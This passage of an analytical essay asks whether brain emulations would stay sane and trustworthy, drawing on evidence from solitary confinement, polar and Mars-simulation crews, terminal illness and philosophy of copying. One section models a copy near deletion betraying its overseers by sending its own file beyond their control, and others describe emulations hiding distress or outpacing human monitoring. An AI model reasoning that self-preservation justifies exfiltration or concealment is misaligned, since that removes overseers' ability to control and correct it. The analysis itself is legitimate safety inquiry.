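Locked-in patients also keep most of the signals from inside the body. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49% of 51 patients reported pain. Most of those in pain had not told the clinical staff, which is a reason to worry about relying on an emulation's own complaints.

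Many psychologists think emotions consist partly of signals from the body. William James argued in the 1880s that fear is largely the perception of one's own pounding heart and tense muscles. If he was right, an emulation without a heartbeat might feel less fear, and so be calmer than its donor. It might also be less caring or less cautious, which would weaken the case for trusting it.

People with spinal cord injuries offer a partial test, because a high injury cuts off feeling from most of the body and much of the brain's control over the heart. In the 1960s the psychologist George Hohmann, who had a spinal injury himself, interviewed 25 injured men. Many said their anger and fear had weakened, and those with the highest injuries reported the greatest loss. Later studies with uninjured comparison groups mostly found little or no such loss. There is little evidence overall, and it relies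 on people's memories of how strongly they used to feel.

Spinal injuries also leave much of the body's communication with the brain intact. The vagus nerve, which carries signals from the heart, lungs and gut, bypasses the spinal cord, and hormones still reach the brain in the blood. So the studies suggest that emotion can survive the loss of much of the feeling from the body, but they provide very little evidence about losing all of it.

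The evidence for signals in the blood is stronger, as the depression common in Cushing's syndrome suggests. An emulation's builders can't simply leave such signals out, because a detailed model of a brain needs some value for cortisol, blood sugar and carbon dioxide, and zero is usually a terrible choice. The brainstem monitors carbon dioxide to control breathing, and when the level rises too far, people feel that they are suffocating, and many panic. An emulation with that value set wrongly might feel something like suffocation for its whole existence, while its overseers saw that its camera and microphone were working and couldn't explain its terror.

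### How far a simulated body would help

A simulated body in a varied virtual world would restore most of the outside signals and the power to act. Hanson's simpler version might restore much of this too, because the McGill cubicle took away variety and even a blurry camera would supply some. But leaving out senses such as smell and taste may do harm. *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain* describes firm evidence that losing sight or hearing raises the risk of depression, and some research that links the loss of smell or taste to loneliness and low mood.

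Of the three, the total loss of outside signals has the best-documented effects and might well cause distress the fastest, but it is also the easiest to prevent. Faulty inside signals look more dangerous in practice, because builders are more likely to get them wrong and less likely to notice. An emulation could report bad eyesight, but if its blood chemistry were wrong, it might know only that it felt dreadful and blame its work or its overseers.

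Recording the donor's heartbeat, breathing and blood for a few weeks before the scan would give the builders something to copy. Playing the recording back would not be enough, because a real heart speeds up when its owner is frightened and slows down afterwards. The simulated body would have to respond to the emulation's brain, and the builders would have to write the rules for those responses from general medical knowledge. This is a smaller problem than the one Dourado describes, but the builders could easily miss something that matters.

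Dourado doubts that later attempts would go much better than the first, but the builders could restart from the original scan each time, changing one signal at a time to see whether the emulation's mood improved. He has a stronger point when he wonders whether anyone would allow those attempts. Finding the right settings could mean running many distressed copies, each of which would suffer if emulations are sentient.

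## What would running fast and alone do to an emulation?

Even an emulation with a good simulated body would need other people, and a fast one would struggle to talk to them. An emulation's speed-up is the number of seconds of subjective time it lives through for each second of clock time. Hanson said on The Jim Rutt Show podcast that a typical emulation would run roughly 1,000 times faster than a person. He had in mind an economy in which emulations compete for nearly all the work. Overseers with only a few emulations could choose a lower speed, but at Hanson's figure an ordinary delay would last roughly 1,000 times longer for the emulation.

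| What happens outside | Clock time | Subjective time at 10 times human speed | Subjective time at 1,000 times human speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person replies to a question | 10 seconds | 1 minute 40 seconds | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| An overseer answers an alarm | 5 minutes | 50 minutes | 3.5 days |
| The overseers go home for the night | 8 hours | 3.3 days | 11 months |
| The overseers take the weekend off | 62 hours | 26 days | 7 years |
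| A month passes | 30 days | 10 months | 82 years |

At 10 times human speed, an emulation could keep up a slow conversation by text. At 1,000 times, a spoken word lasting 0.4 seconds would take nearly seven minutes to hear, at a pitch far too low for human ears. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second would show the emulation a new one every 33 seconds. A live view of the outside world would come close to the unchanging input that the McGill volunteers found hard to bear, unless a virtual world filled the gaps. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that communication delays would also make the Earth feel bigger. Light needs about 0.13 seconds to reach the far side of the world and come back, which would feel like more than two minutes at this speed.

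### Why company changes the case

Speed does no harm by itself. In the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), an emulation's next state depends on its input and current state, not on how long the computer takes to calculate each step. If its body, surroundings and companions all sped up with it, the emulation would go through the same states as at human speed and would be no more likely to break down in any given subjective year. The harm comes from inputs that don't speed up, and other people are the hardest of these to replace.

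Other emulations could take their place. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes two emulations who are dating when one has to move to a job that runs at 10,000 times human speed. The other works in a nightclub that runs at 100 times, so they can no longer have a normal conversation. She gives him a copy of herself, which he runs at his own speed when he is lonely. Hanson expected communities to settle on a common fast speed once there were enough emulations to make it economical.

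An emulation that had company might find long waits for replies from outsiders quite bearable. In 1800, an East India Company official in Calcutta could wait a year for an answer from London. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience a wait of roughly that length if an overseer replied the next morning. Such officials had colleagues and often family around them, and the wait did not usually drive them mad.

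But each companion would need about as much computing power as the emulation itself, so an operator would have to pay for two emulations to get one worker. Pausing the emulation whenever its overseers were away would remove the waits, but also much of the benefit of running it fast. Leaving a fast emulation running alone is therefore the cheapest way to get a lot of work out of it.

Even a happy community of fast emulations would experience long gaps between contacts with ordinary people. In one clock month its members would live through 82 years, about the time between the Second World War and today. By the end they could be sane and still have little in common with their overseers.

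### What could happen before anyone looked

If an emulation ran at 1,000 times human speed, an overseer who answered an alarm in five minutes would arrive 3.5 subjective days after the trouble started. Doctors usually diagnose major depression only after two weeks of symptoms, which the emulation could go through in 20 minutes. If it became depressed on Friday evening, it could have recovered and relapsed several times by Monday. The overseers would find out only if it told them or they read the records.

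An overseer could not read all the records. In one clock hour the emulation would live through about 42 days. If it worked eight hours in each of them, and the overseer could check the work ten times faster than the emulation did it, checking one clock hour's output would take about 33 hours. Software could pause the emulation automatically, much faster than a person could, but even a one-second delay would last about 17 minutes for the emulation.

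Running faster also raises the risk of breakdown in each clock month. Suppose the risk is 1% per subjective year, which testers could easily fail to detect. If it stays constant, the chance of at least one breakdown in a clock month that contains 82 subjective years is 1 − 0.99^82, or 56%. A person with the same yearly risk would have less than a 0.1% chance in the same month. The real figure for an emulation might be lower, because someone who has stayed well for decades has probably shown some resilience.

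Running fast would at least make testing quick. A subjective year would take less than nine clock hours, so operators could see how an emulation coped with a year in a particular job before relying on it. But they would learn little if they gave it company during the test and then left it alone at work.

### Prisoners in solitary confinement

The closest human analogy for an emulation left running alone is solitary confinement, in which prisoners spend 22 to 24 hours a day in a cell with very little human contact. According to *Shrinking the footprint of the criminal legal system*, about 48,000 people were in solitary confinement in the United States in 2021, and a tenth of them had been there for three years.

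Haney's *The Psychological Effects of Solitary Confinement* (2018) describes the findings since the early nineteenth century as "strikingly consistent." But many of the older studies had no comparison group. Mental illness is common among prisoners in general, so studies of only those in solitary would consistently find it even if solitary was not the cause.

Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2020), in *Shedding Light on “the Hole”*, included only studies that compared isolated prisoners with the general prison population. They found 13, covering 382,440 people, most of them in the United States. They could combine the measures of psychological symptoms from five of the studies, with 4,517 prisoners. The isolated prisoners' symptoms were worse by 0.45 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.29 to 0.61. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average isolated prisoner had worse symptoms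 than about two-thirds of the others. The gap was 0.41 for anxiety and depression, 0.38 for hostility and aggression, and 0.35 for psychotic symptoms.

Some of that gap probably existed before the isolation. Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2025), in *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement*, found that prisoners with a mental disorder had 23% higher odds of being put in solitary as a punishment. Luigi and colleagues doubt that prior illness explains the whole effect, because the effect rose to 0.51 when they left out a study made up entirely of mentally ill prisoners. This is weak evidence, since the isolated prisoners in the remaining studies could still have been less healthy to begin with.

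Stronger evidence comes from studies that adjusted for earlier mental health problems. Luigi and colleagues describe two that found more self-harm among isolated prisoners, by a factor of 1.56 in one and 6.89 in the other. Another study followed 229,274 people after their release. Those who had been in solitary were 1.78 times as likely to kill themselves within a year, after adjustment for factors including mental health treatment and criminal record. The increase in deaths from all causes was not statistically significant when Luigi and colleagues combined this study with a smaller Danish one.

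The comparisons may also miss the worst cases, because prisoners who break down badly enough can leave solitary for a hospital. Giguère and colleagues describe interviews with 55 prisoners who had no mental disorder before they went into solitary. Staff moved 40% of them to a psychiatric unit after they got worse, threatened suicide or attempted it. The study had no control group, and some of the men may have been trying to get out of their cells.

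Full psychotic disorders seem to be rare even in solitary, where the evidence points much more often to distress and hostility. Luigi and colleagues think that milder psychotic symptoms may not last long after solitary ends. How staff behave may matter too. In a small 1982 study that Luigi and colleagues rate as low in quality, prisoners seemed as troubled by staff attitudes as by the isolation, and those who had spent longer in solitary were more hostile. If the same is true of emulations, overseers who were merely slow to reply might cause less resentment than contemptuous ones.

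Almost nothing is known about how the harm grows with time. Luigi and colleagues could not get consistent data on how long the prisoners had been isolated. Giguère and colleagues report a survey in Louisiana in which each 90 days of disciplinary confinement raised the odds of later self-harm by 3%. If the odds compounded at that rate over the seven years that an emulation might spend alone during a weekend, they would rise by a factor of about 2.3. But this is a very long extrapolation from a small effect in one survey.

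### The Colorado dispute

The most controversial study in this field found little harm. *One Year Longitudinal Study of the Psychological Effects of Administrative Segregation* (O'Keefe, Klebe and colleagues, 2010) followed about 270 male prisoners in Colorado for a year. Most had faced a hearing that could send them to long-term solitary, and some went there while others returned to ordinary prisons. The researchers split both groups into men with and without a mental illness, and added a group from a psychiatric prison. Roughly every three months, the men filled in questionnaires about symptoms such as depression, anxiety and psychosis.

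In the study, 7% of the men got worse, 20% improved, and the rest stayed about the same. The researchers had expected the men in solitary to get worse, and the mentally ill ones to get worse fastest, but neither happened. Every group improved most between the first two tests, possibly because the first came around the time of a hearing or a transfer, a bad time for most people. The men in solitary had many more symptoms than the general public, but so did most of the comparison groups.

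In *"Fatal Flaws" in the Colorado Solitary Confinement Study* (2010), the psychiatrist Stuart Grassian objected that prisoners have good reasons to hide weakness, and that the researchers had told them the study was about how inmates adjust to prison. He preferred the prison's records, which listed 37 psychiatric crises among 59 mentally ill men in solitary and 3 among 33 in ordinary prisons. He put the probability of so large a gap arising by chance at about 1 in 5,000.

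That calculation treats every crisis as independent of the others. O'Keefe later explained in *Reflections on Colorado's Administrative Segregation Study* that one prisoner had numerous crises and a long history of self-harm before the study. She also admitted that her team had counted crises too generously. She argued that Grassian's reasoning could make the psychiatric prison look twice as harmful as solitary, because about twice as many of its inmates had crises.

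Other criticisms are harder to answer. In *The Effects of Solitary Confinement*, a critic objected that the groups had mixed and that solitary might have harmed the men before the study began. O'Keefe concedes that some men left solitary during the year and some from the comparison groups entered it. The men in solitary had also spent an average of 30 days in segregation before their first test. The National Institute of Justice, which funded the study, warned that the groups might not be strictly comparable because the men were not assigned at random. Most of the critics' complaints don't necessarily imply bad faith, and Human Rights Watch (2011) published a defence of the researchers' integrity by an outside member of the study's advisory committee.

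These faults could easily hide an effect as large as the one Luigi and colleagues found, but they are less likely to have hidden a general collapse. However, the conditions were mild for solitary confinement, and prisoners could earn televisions and more family visits by behaving well. O'Keefe advises against applying the results to harsher prisons. An emulation with only a text channel would live in harsher conditions than any of these prisoners, while one with a virtual landscape, a library and interesting work might live in better ones.

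Overseers of emulations would have the same trouble measuring distress. The questionnaires and the crisis records gave different pictures of the same men, and an emulation that expected to lose its job or its existence for admitting its troubles would have as much reason as a prisoner to hide them.

### Polar winters and a pretend trip to Mars

People who choose isolation seem to cope better. The crews of Antarctic research stations spend the winter cut off from the rest of the world, with little daylight and the same few companions. In a 2008 review of research on polar expeditions, Lawrence Palinkas and Peter Suedfeld estimated that about 5% of expedition members met the criteria for a psychiatric disorder. Many more slept badly, felt low or quarrelled. Palinkas and Suedfeld also found that some people came home healthier and more confident that they could look after themselves.

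Polar crews are rarely isolated for more than a year, but from June 2010 to November 2011 six men lived for 520 days in a sealed facility in Moscow that imitated a spacecraft on its way to Mars and back. Basner, Dinges and colleagues gave them weekly questionnaires and reaction tests and tracked their sleep with wrist monitors (*Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, 2014). The men were healthy volunteers aged 27 to 38 who had trained together, and any of them could leave at any time.

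None of the six crew members left or had a psychiatric emergency, but only two avoided distress or disturbed behaviour. One man reported symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks, though these amounted to mild depression in only seven weeks and moderate depression in one. Another developed insomnia that worsened during the mission, and he made most of the crew's errors on the reaction test. The other two came to sleep at different times from the rest of the crew. One lived on a cycle of about 25 hours, and the other slept partly in the daytime.

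The men may have been more distressed than they reported in the questionnaires. Before the mission, they took a test of how much they distort their answers to make a good impression. The man who reported depression had the lowest score, so his crewmates might have felt just as bad and been less willing to admit it.

Shorter confinements have caused less trouble. *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System* describes the effects of a 105-day pilot for the Mars project as limited, with no change in the men's stress hormones or reported stress. But duration isn't the only factor. In an earlier Moscow experiment, a man left after 63 days, probably because of a conflict at a New Year's party. Unlike the Mars crew, the groups in that experiment had not met or trained together beforehand.

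Prison staff put people in solitary against their will, often as a punishment and sometimes without a release date. The Mars volunteers had one another, but they also had a mission that the public was following, and they knew when it would end. No study separates the effect of company from the effects of choice and purpose, so the crews' better health only partly supports the idea that company would protect a fast emulation.

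An emulation could resemble either group. Its donor might have volunteered eagerly, but the emulation could not leave. Its overseers could give it a purpose and an end date, but if it ran at 1,000 times human speed and they went away for a weekend, it would wait about seven years for them to return.

The Mars crew's conflicts may be the most useful finding for anyone planning to run a whole community of fast emulations. The men reported 41 conflicts with mission control and 8 with one another. Two of the men reported 85% of all the conflicts, so their personalities may explain much of the pattern. Still, the crew and mission control shared the same goals, and their communication delays were much shorter than those a fast emulation would face. Basner and colleagues suggest that more independence for the crew might have reduced the friction. Overseers who followed this advice would supervise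 their emulations less in order to keep them happier.

### Lives longer than any human's

An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience a thousand years in one calendar year. Hanson guessed in 1994 that after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years emulations might go mad "in some now unknown way", or become less and less able to learn. He was reasoning by analogy with other software, which can reach the limits of its capacity. On the podcast he said an emulation would retire after only about a subjective century, because its mind would have become too fragile to compete with younger workers. That is a much milder fate than madness, and a retired emulation could still be good company.

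There is no direct evidence for either view, because the oldest person on reliable record lived to 122. In old people, we can't easily separate the effects of long experience from those of dying cells and damaged blood vessels, which an emulation's builders would have no reason to copy. In SAMHSA's survey, mental illness was less common among older adults than among younger ones. This does not suggest that experience alone wears a mind out, but the survey compared different generations and could not include people who had already died.

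Brains also forget, so an emulation might never fill up in the way Hanson's analogy implies. But after a thousand years it might remember nothing of its donor's life, including the people and events that taught the donor to be honest or kind. It could then be sane but no longer have the character that made its overseers choose that donor.

Small errors in the model would also have longer to add up. Suppose a fault in the rules for long-term change raises the emulation's anxiety by 0.1% per subjective year, and nothing in the brain corrects it. After ten years the increase would be 1%, which no test of mood could detect. After 80 years it would be 8%, still small enough to attribute to the donor's temperament. After a thousand years the emulation would be 2.7 times as anxious as at the start. Real brains correct many such drifts, but natural selection has not favored corrections that last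 longer than a human lifetime.

Builders could look for these problems by running an emulation for a thousand subjective years, which would take one clock year. If they gave it other fast emulations for company, they would learn how that donor fares in those conditions, but much less about other donors. Hanson suggested avoiding old age by saving a backup of each trained emulation while it was still young enough to learn. Its operators could restart from the backup whenever the running copy grew too old, but they would have to decide what to do with the old copy.

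## How would emulations take being copied and deleted?

Restarting an emulation from its backup leaves the operators with two copies, and they may want to pay for only one. They could pause the old copy, saving its state so it can run again, or delete it. If this worked well, they might do it every day. Nobody has been paused or deleted in this way, so the evidence consists of arguments and analogies with people who knew they were about to die.

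Waking up as a copy could be distressing in itself. Hanson imagined an emulated contract lawyer who gets an offer from someone willing to pay for a second copy of her. For simplicity, he supposed that the original would keep whatever the two could not share, such as a painting, a spouse or a job. The copy would start with nothing, and might even be in debt if a lender had paid for its computer and expected repayment from its wages. Yet it would remember the wedding as well as the original did, and from its point of view it would have lost a marriage and a career in an instant.

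Hanson thinks such a lawyer might agree if she judged that the copy's life would be worth living. But she would make that judgement while she still had her spouse and job. If she expected to carry on as the original, she would be accepting hardship on someone else's behalf, and the copy would remember having agreed to it. Operators could reduce the loss by copying whole teams together, which Hanson mentions, or by copying couples together.

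Novelists have thought about this more than scientists. Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994) opens with a man who wakes as a copy, tries to end his own run and finds that the original has disabled the option. When Hanson and Hughes, a bioethicist, debated emulations by email in 2006, Hughes brought up David Brin's novel *Kiln People*, whose characters send short-lived copies of themselves to work. The copies still agonise over whether they are separate people with a right to live. These stories have shaped how people imagine copying, but they are not evidence of what a real copy would feel. They could still affect a real copy if the donor had read them and the copy woke up expecting the worst.

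### Why a copy might accept deletion

The main argument that copies would accept deletion is economic. People work much better when fresh than when tired, bored or distracted. Shulman pointed out that an operator could save an emulation's state at its best moment, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was done. He guessed that this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. Operators could also improve training by trying different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, building on the best results and deleting the rest.

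Copying and deleting emulations works much better if the copies don't object. Shulman wrote that self-concerned copies "would prefer to escape". Cheap copying would also push wages down until they barely covered the cost of the hardware. Then even a modest advantage in productivity would let willing copies outbid the others for computers. He therefore expected an unregulated market to fill up with what he called superorganisms, groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. A government could forbid this, but a country that allowed it might grow so fast that it overtook the others.

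If he is right, most emulations in such an economy would be calm about deletion, because the ones that minded would have been outcompeted. But we couldn't infer from this how a particular donor's emulation would react. The first few emulations run in a laboratory would be copies of ordinary people, before any competition had selected among them.

Some ordinary people might be willing anyway. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is "Relation R" rather than identity. Relation R is made up of psychological connections, such as memories and intentions, and overlapping chains of those connections over time. Suppose an operator saves an emulation at nine o'clock, starts a copy from the saved state and deletes the copy at ten. On Parfit's view, almost everything that matters about the copy survives in the saved state and in any other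 copies made from it, and only an hour of memories is lost. Hanson compared this to getting too drunk at a party to remember what happened.

Deleting a copy becomes less like forgetting a party the longer the copy runs. A copy that worked for a single clock day at 1,000 times human speed would live through about 2.7 years, in which it might make friends, change its opinions and fall in love. Hanson said in his debate with Hughes that copies would diverge quickly enough that we should mostly treat them as separate people. A copy would also know beforehand that it was going to be deleted and could dread it, whereas someone who drinks too much at a party doesn't usually know that he will forget it.

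A copy might also accept deletion for a cause. Shulman gives the example of a soldier who would die for her country, and who might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Her willingness doesn't depend on any theory of identity, but it does depend on the cause, and soldiers who would die for their country would not generally die to finish a set of accounts on time.

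Hanson thought Shulman was asking for more devotion than operators would need. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argued that the terms of a copy's life could be agreed before it was made. The copy would start with certain resources, and its life would end when it could no longer pay to live. He noted that farmers have long faced starvation if they couldn't get enough food from their land, yet ordinary property rights, contracts and trade continued. Operators would have to select somewhat for people who accept such deals peacefully, but much less than they would for loyal superorganisms.

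However, a farmer in a bad year could hope for rain or a loan, while a copy made for one task would know when it was going to end. The copy would also be held to an agreement it had made when the end was further off. It would remember agreeing, which gives the agreement more force than one made by a stranger, but people often regret promises they clearly remember making.

Copies that were calm about deletion could still be dangerous. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. A 90% chance of death would strongly deter self-concerned individuals from attacking. For a superorganism, which could replace the dead from saved copies, the losses would be "no worse than the normal deletion and replacement of everyday affairs". Fear of death helps make people cautious,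 and overseers who chose copies without it would give up some of the familiarity that made a human mind seem predictable.

### Would a copy feel what its theory says?

Shulman supported his argument with a 2009 survey in which slightly more philosophers thought a person would survive a teletransporter than thought the person would die. The machine destroys the body and builds a functionally identical one somewhere else. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, repeated the survey in 2020 with a wider group. In its *Survey Results*, 35% of the 1,575 who answered accepted or leaned towards survival and 40% towards death. PhilPapers warns against comparing these results directly with those from 2009, so the apparent shift may not mean anyone changed their mind.

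The 2020 survey also asked about mind uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces the brain. Of the 1,016 philosophers who answered, 27% chose survival and 54% chose death. That is a problem for a scheme that relies on people finding Parfit's view obvious. But people who think uploading is death are less likely to volunteer for it, so donors would probably lean towards seeing it as survival.

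Neither question covered two copies existing at once, which is harder to think about. Many philosophers hold that a person who splits in two can't be identical to just one of the results, because the choice of which one would be arbitrary. *Must Objects Which Undergo Fission Cease to Exist?* (2026) rejects that argument. If its conclusion is correct, there might be a fact about which of two copies is the original person, and the other copy could have been wrong to take comfort in its sibling's survival.

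The physicist Adrian Kent adds in *Replication Ethics* that we can't rule out science one day discovering a further fact about personal identity, though he doesn't predict it. He compares this to paternity. Before anyone knew about DNA, a man whom everyone treated as a child's father simply was the father, and there seemed to be no further fact to discover. Genetics revealed one, and many people care about it. Such a discovery about identity might force an emulation that relied on Parfit's view to stay calm to give up that view.

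In practice, people's feelings might not follow their theories. In an online discussion about meeting one's own copy, one person said he would want to end himself at once, because the copy was just as good a continuation of him. He then admitted he might not have the willpower, and that he couldn't quite feel what he believed. Another participant thought his generosity towards his copies would wear off. When he made a sacrifice for another copy, he would remember the sacrifice and the other copy would remember the benefit, so experience would gradually teach him to stop.

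Some experimental evidence suggests that people find it hard to identify with two people at once. Participants in *Is personal identity intransitive?* (2024), a study of how people judge identical duplicates, reported that they could not imagine both perspectives simultaneously. An emulation whose operator told it that it would live on in another copy might accept this and still be able to picture only itself stopping.

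### Monks who deny the self

Buddhism teaches that no lasting self exists and that the fear of death rests on an illusion, so Buddhists provide the best human test of whether a theory of the self reduces that fear. *Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) compared 60 Tibetan monastics with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus in India and Americans, 520 people in all. When participants rated how similar they expected to be to their future selves, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same), the monastics averaged 6 and the Americans 79. The monastics rated their belief in an unchanging core self at 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.5 for the Americans.

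Asked what reassured them about death, 95% of the monastics ticked the statement that no self stays the same across time anyway, while none of the American Christians did. Yet on a questionnaire about what frightened them about dying in a year's time, the monastics were significantly more afraid than any other group. Nichols and colleagues had predicted that they would be the least afraid because of their belief about the self. The monastics were also the least willing to give up a slightly longer life so that someone else could live longer, a sacrifice close to what members of a superorganism would have to make.

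According to Lion's Roar's *Study Suggests Tibetan Buddhist Monastics Have an Above-average Fear of Death*, the monastics scored especially high on the fear of self-annihilation, which Buddhist doctrine is supposed to remove. The researchers speculated that the fear of death may be too instinctive for a philosophical belief to control.

I would not read too much into one survey of 60 monastics, some still in training. The groups differed in much more than their beliefs about the self, and monks may think more about death than other people do. The doctrine also offers a different comfort from Parfit's, since it teaches that there was never a lasting self to lose, while a copy could take comfort in another copy having the same memories and plans. But the study does show that people can hold a belief sincerely, train in it for years and say that it helps them, and still be very afraid of death.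 Asking donors about their views on personal identity would therefore be a poor way to predict how their emulations would take deletion.

### People who know they will die soon

Terminally ill people are the nearest human equivalent of a copy with a known end. A 2011 meta-analysis by the psychiatrist Alex Mitchell and colleagues pooled 24 studies in which clinicians had interviewed a total of 4,007 palliative care patients, and found that about 16.5% had depression. That is well above the rate in the general population, but the team found almost the same rate (16.3%) among cancer patients in ordinary hospital care, many of whom would recover. Being close to death did not seem to add much to the risk of depression that comes with serious illness.

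This suggests that most people can foresee their own death without becoming clinically depressed, although the sickest patients were often too ill to interview. Emulations might do better, because they would have no pain or nausea unless someone simulated it. They might also do worse, because the patients usually had weeks or months to get used to the news, and many had family with them. Doctors could rarely give them an exact date, which left room for hope. A copy might get an hour's notice, and would know that somebody had decided it should die.

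Prisoners on death row do face a fixed date that other people have chosen. *Dying Is Unexpectedly Positive* (Goranson et al., 2017) compared the last words of executed prisoners with last words written by people imagining themselves in that position. The prisoners' words were more positive and less negative, and the same was true of blog posts by terminally ill patients. As with locked-in syndrome, people imagined the situation as worse than those in it described. But condemned prisoners in the United States often wait more than a decade for execution, which gives them plenty of time to prepare, and they know that the public will read what they say.

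Many laboratory experiments once seemed to show that even a brief reminder of death changes how people behave. In a typical experiment, students write a few sentences about their own death or a neutral topic such as watching television, then rate the writers of two essays, one praising their country and one criticising it. Students who wrote about death are supposed to favour the patriotic writer more strongly. A 2010 meta-analysis of 277 such experiments found a moderate average effect (a correlation of 0.35). If the effect were real, frequent reminders of deletion might make emulations more loyal to their own group and more hostile to outsiders, possibly including their overseers.

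The effect has not replicated well. *Many Labs 4* (2022), a project led by the psychologist Richard Klein, repeated one of the classic experiments in 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants and found no effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised the laboratories. This removes one reason for expecting reminders of deletion to turn copies against people. It doesn't show that copies would be calm, because spending a few minutes writing about death in a psychology department is very different from expecting to die at a set time.

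### A copy with little to lose

A copy could be lucid, free of depression and still dangerous if it wanted to go on living. Suppose it would gain G by betraying its overseers, for example by sending its own file to a computer they don't control. They would catch it with probability p and then take away the rest of its life, which it values at L. If it cares only about itself, it will betray them whenever G is greater than pL. L is large for a copy that expects to live for decades, but close to zero for one that expects deletion in ten minutes. Almost any gain would be enough for the second copy to betray its overseers, even if they were certain to catch it. If it ran at 1,000 times human speed, it would also have about a week of subjective time to plan in those ten minutes.

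Overseers could try to hide the time of deletion, but a copy that knew how its operators worked would suspect that every task was its last. Hanson mentions holding all copies responsible for what any one of them does, and a lender could refuse credit to a whole family of copies if one of them defaulted on purpose. Such rules would deter a copy that cared about its siblings, but not the more worrying kind that had stopped caring.

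Most people's honesty doesn't depend on a calculation like this. If it did, dying people would commit far more crimes. Condemned prisoners again provide some evidence. Missouri began housing them with other prisoners in 1991, and the psychologist Mark Cunningham and colleagues followed their behaviour for about a decade. The condemned prisoners were violent about as often as prisoners serving life without parole, and less often than prisoners who could hope for release. This is reassuring, given that many of them had already killed someone. But they could still lose visits, privileges and their appeals, so L was small for them but not zero, and they couldn't escape by sending a file, as an emulation might.

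Pausing copies instead of deleting them would raise L, because a copy that expected to run again would have a future to protect. Pausing frees up the same computing power as deletion and requires only storage. But the copy would have to believe the promise to run it again, and a copy in storage can't find out that its overseers have broken that promise.

### Stolen copies

Someone could also steal a copy and mistreat it. Hanson warned that if pirates stole even one copy of an emulation, they might secretly run millions more and use torture to make them work. Torturing software would leave no physical evidence. Shulman thought people would have a much greater incentive to steal emulations than today's programs, because businesses spend far more on labour than on software. Patents and copyright might help, but he expected great ethical and practical difficulties in enforcing them.

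The short story "Lena" (2021), by the writer known as qntm, made this idea vivid for many readers. It is written as an encyclopedia article about the first person whose brain scan became a standard file, and describes in flat technical prose how operators get useful work out of him. Like *Permutation City*, it is fiction and not evidence of how likely such treatment is.

Piracy would be horrific for the stolen copies and a security problem for the legitimate overseers. A stolen copy would know whatever the original knew on the day of the theft, including passwords and colleagues' habits. Hanson noted that people could combine crude methods such as torture with "the ability to rerun experiments from identical starting points". If a threat or a lie failed, the captors could reset the copy and try a different one until something worked. Whatever worked would probably also work on the copies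 that weren't stolen, since they came from the same donor and would share many of the same fears.

The threat of theft could make even well-treated emulations harder to work with. Hanson expected them to be "somewhat paranoid about security", perhaps preferring physical bodies with skulls rigged to self-destruct, and to be wary of travelling as data. Such an emulation might refuse a routine backup or a move to another computer. A copy that had just woken up also could not easily tell its overseers from thieves, because thieves would say the same reassuring things. It would be sensible for the copy to be suspicious, but that could make it harder for its overseers to get the honest reports they depend on.

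### Many copies with one weakness

Copying changes the risk of breakdown even if every copy is as healthy as its donor. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 copies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down during a project. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one breakdown is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. If the copies share a weakness so that all of them break down or none do, the probability is 0.1%, but any breakdown would affect all 1,000.

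Real copies would fall somewhere in between. Suppose that there is a 1% chance of some event that upsets all the copies, and that each copy then has a 10% chance of breaking down, while nothing happens to them otherwise. Each copy still has a 1 in 1,000 chance overall, and the expected number of breakdowns is one in every case. The distribution is very different:

| How the copies' risks are related | At least 1 breakdown | At least 10 | At least 500 |
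| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 63% | About 1 in 9 million | Practically zero |
| One event upsets them all | 1% | 1% | Practically zero |
| Fully shared weakness | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

An operator who only wanted to avoid trouble would prefer the bottom row, where things go wrong least often, but an overseer worried about catastrophe would prefer the top row. A single broken copy among 1,000 is a nuisance, because the other 999 can do its work and report it. If they all break down together, only people are left to notice, and they may be thinking 1,000 times more slowly than the emulations.

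The copies' risks of breaking down would be close to independent if breakdowns came mainly from random noise in each brain, or from experiences that differ between copies. Hanson thought that copies in a large family would try hard to be different from one another, citing a claim that identical twins who live together are less alike than those reared apart. That would make their risks a little more independent. But copies doing the same job for the same overseers would have much the same experiences, and some events would reach all of them. For example, if the project announced that it was ending and its copies faced deletion, every copy would hear the news at about the same time, with the same memories, temperament and reason to break down or rebel.

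Using several donors would help more. Suppose the 1,000 copies came from ten donors, 100 from each, and that all copies of one donor shared any weakness but copies of different donors shared none. The chance that at least one group of 100 fails would rise to about 1%, but the chance that all ten fail together would be negligible. Competition might not produce this mix of donors. Hanson expected that if scanning stayed expensive, or if computers were cheap enough to run the first emulations very fast, "billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads" might fill almost all the jobs. Even with many donors, every copy would still share any fault in the software they all run on.

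## When does distress make a mind untrustworthy?

According to the argument from distress, distress damages conduct, but its supporters seldom explain how. Hanson and Dourado predicted madness, and Krzanowski and Krzanowski argued that emulations would be liable to mental disorder, but they mostly did not describe the accident or betrayal that might follow. Plenty of depressed and frightened people keep their promises, and a thousand copies of an emulation could all become miserable at once without doing anything their overseers need to fear, so the link between distress and bad conduct needs evidence of its own. Nearly all of that evidence comes from people in demanding jobs, in captivity or in treatment, and applies to emulations only by analogy.

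To be trustworthy, an emulation has to act predictably on values its overseers share and report truthfully on its own state and actions. Distress could interfere with any of these.

### Five routes to misconduct

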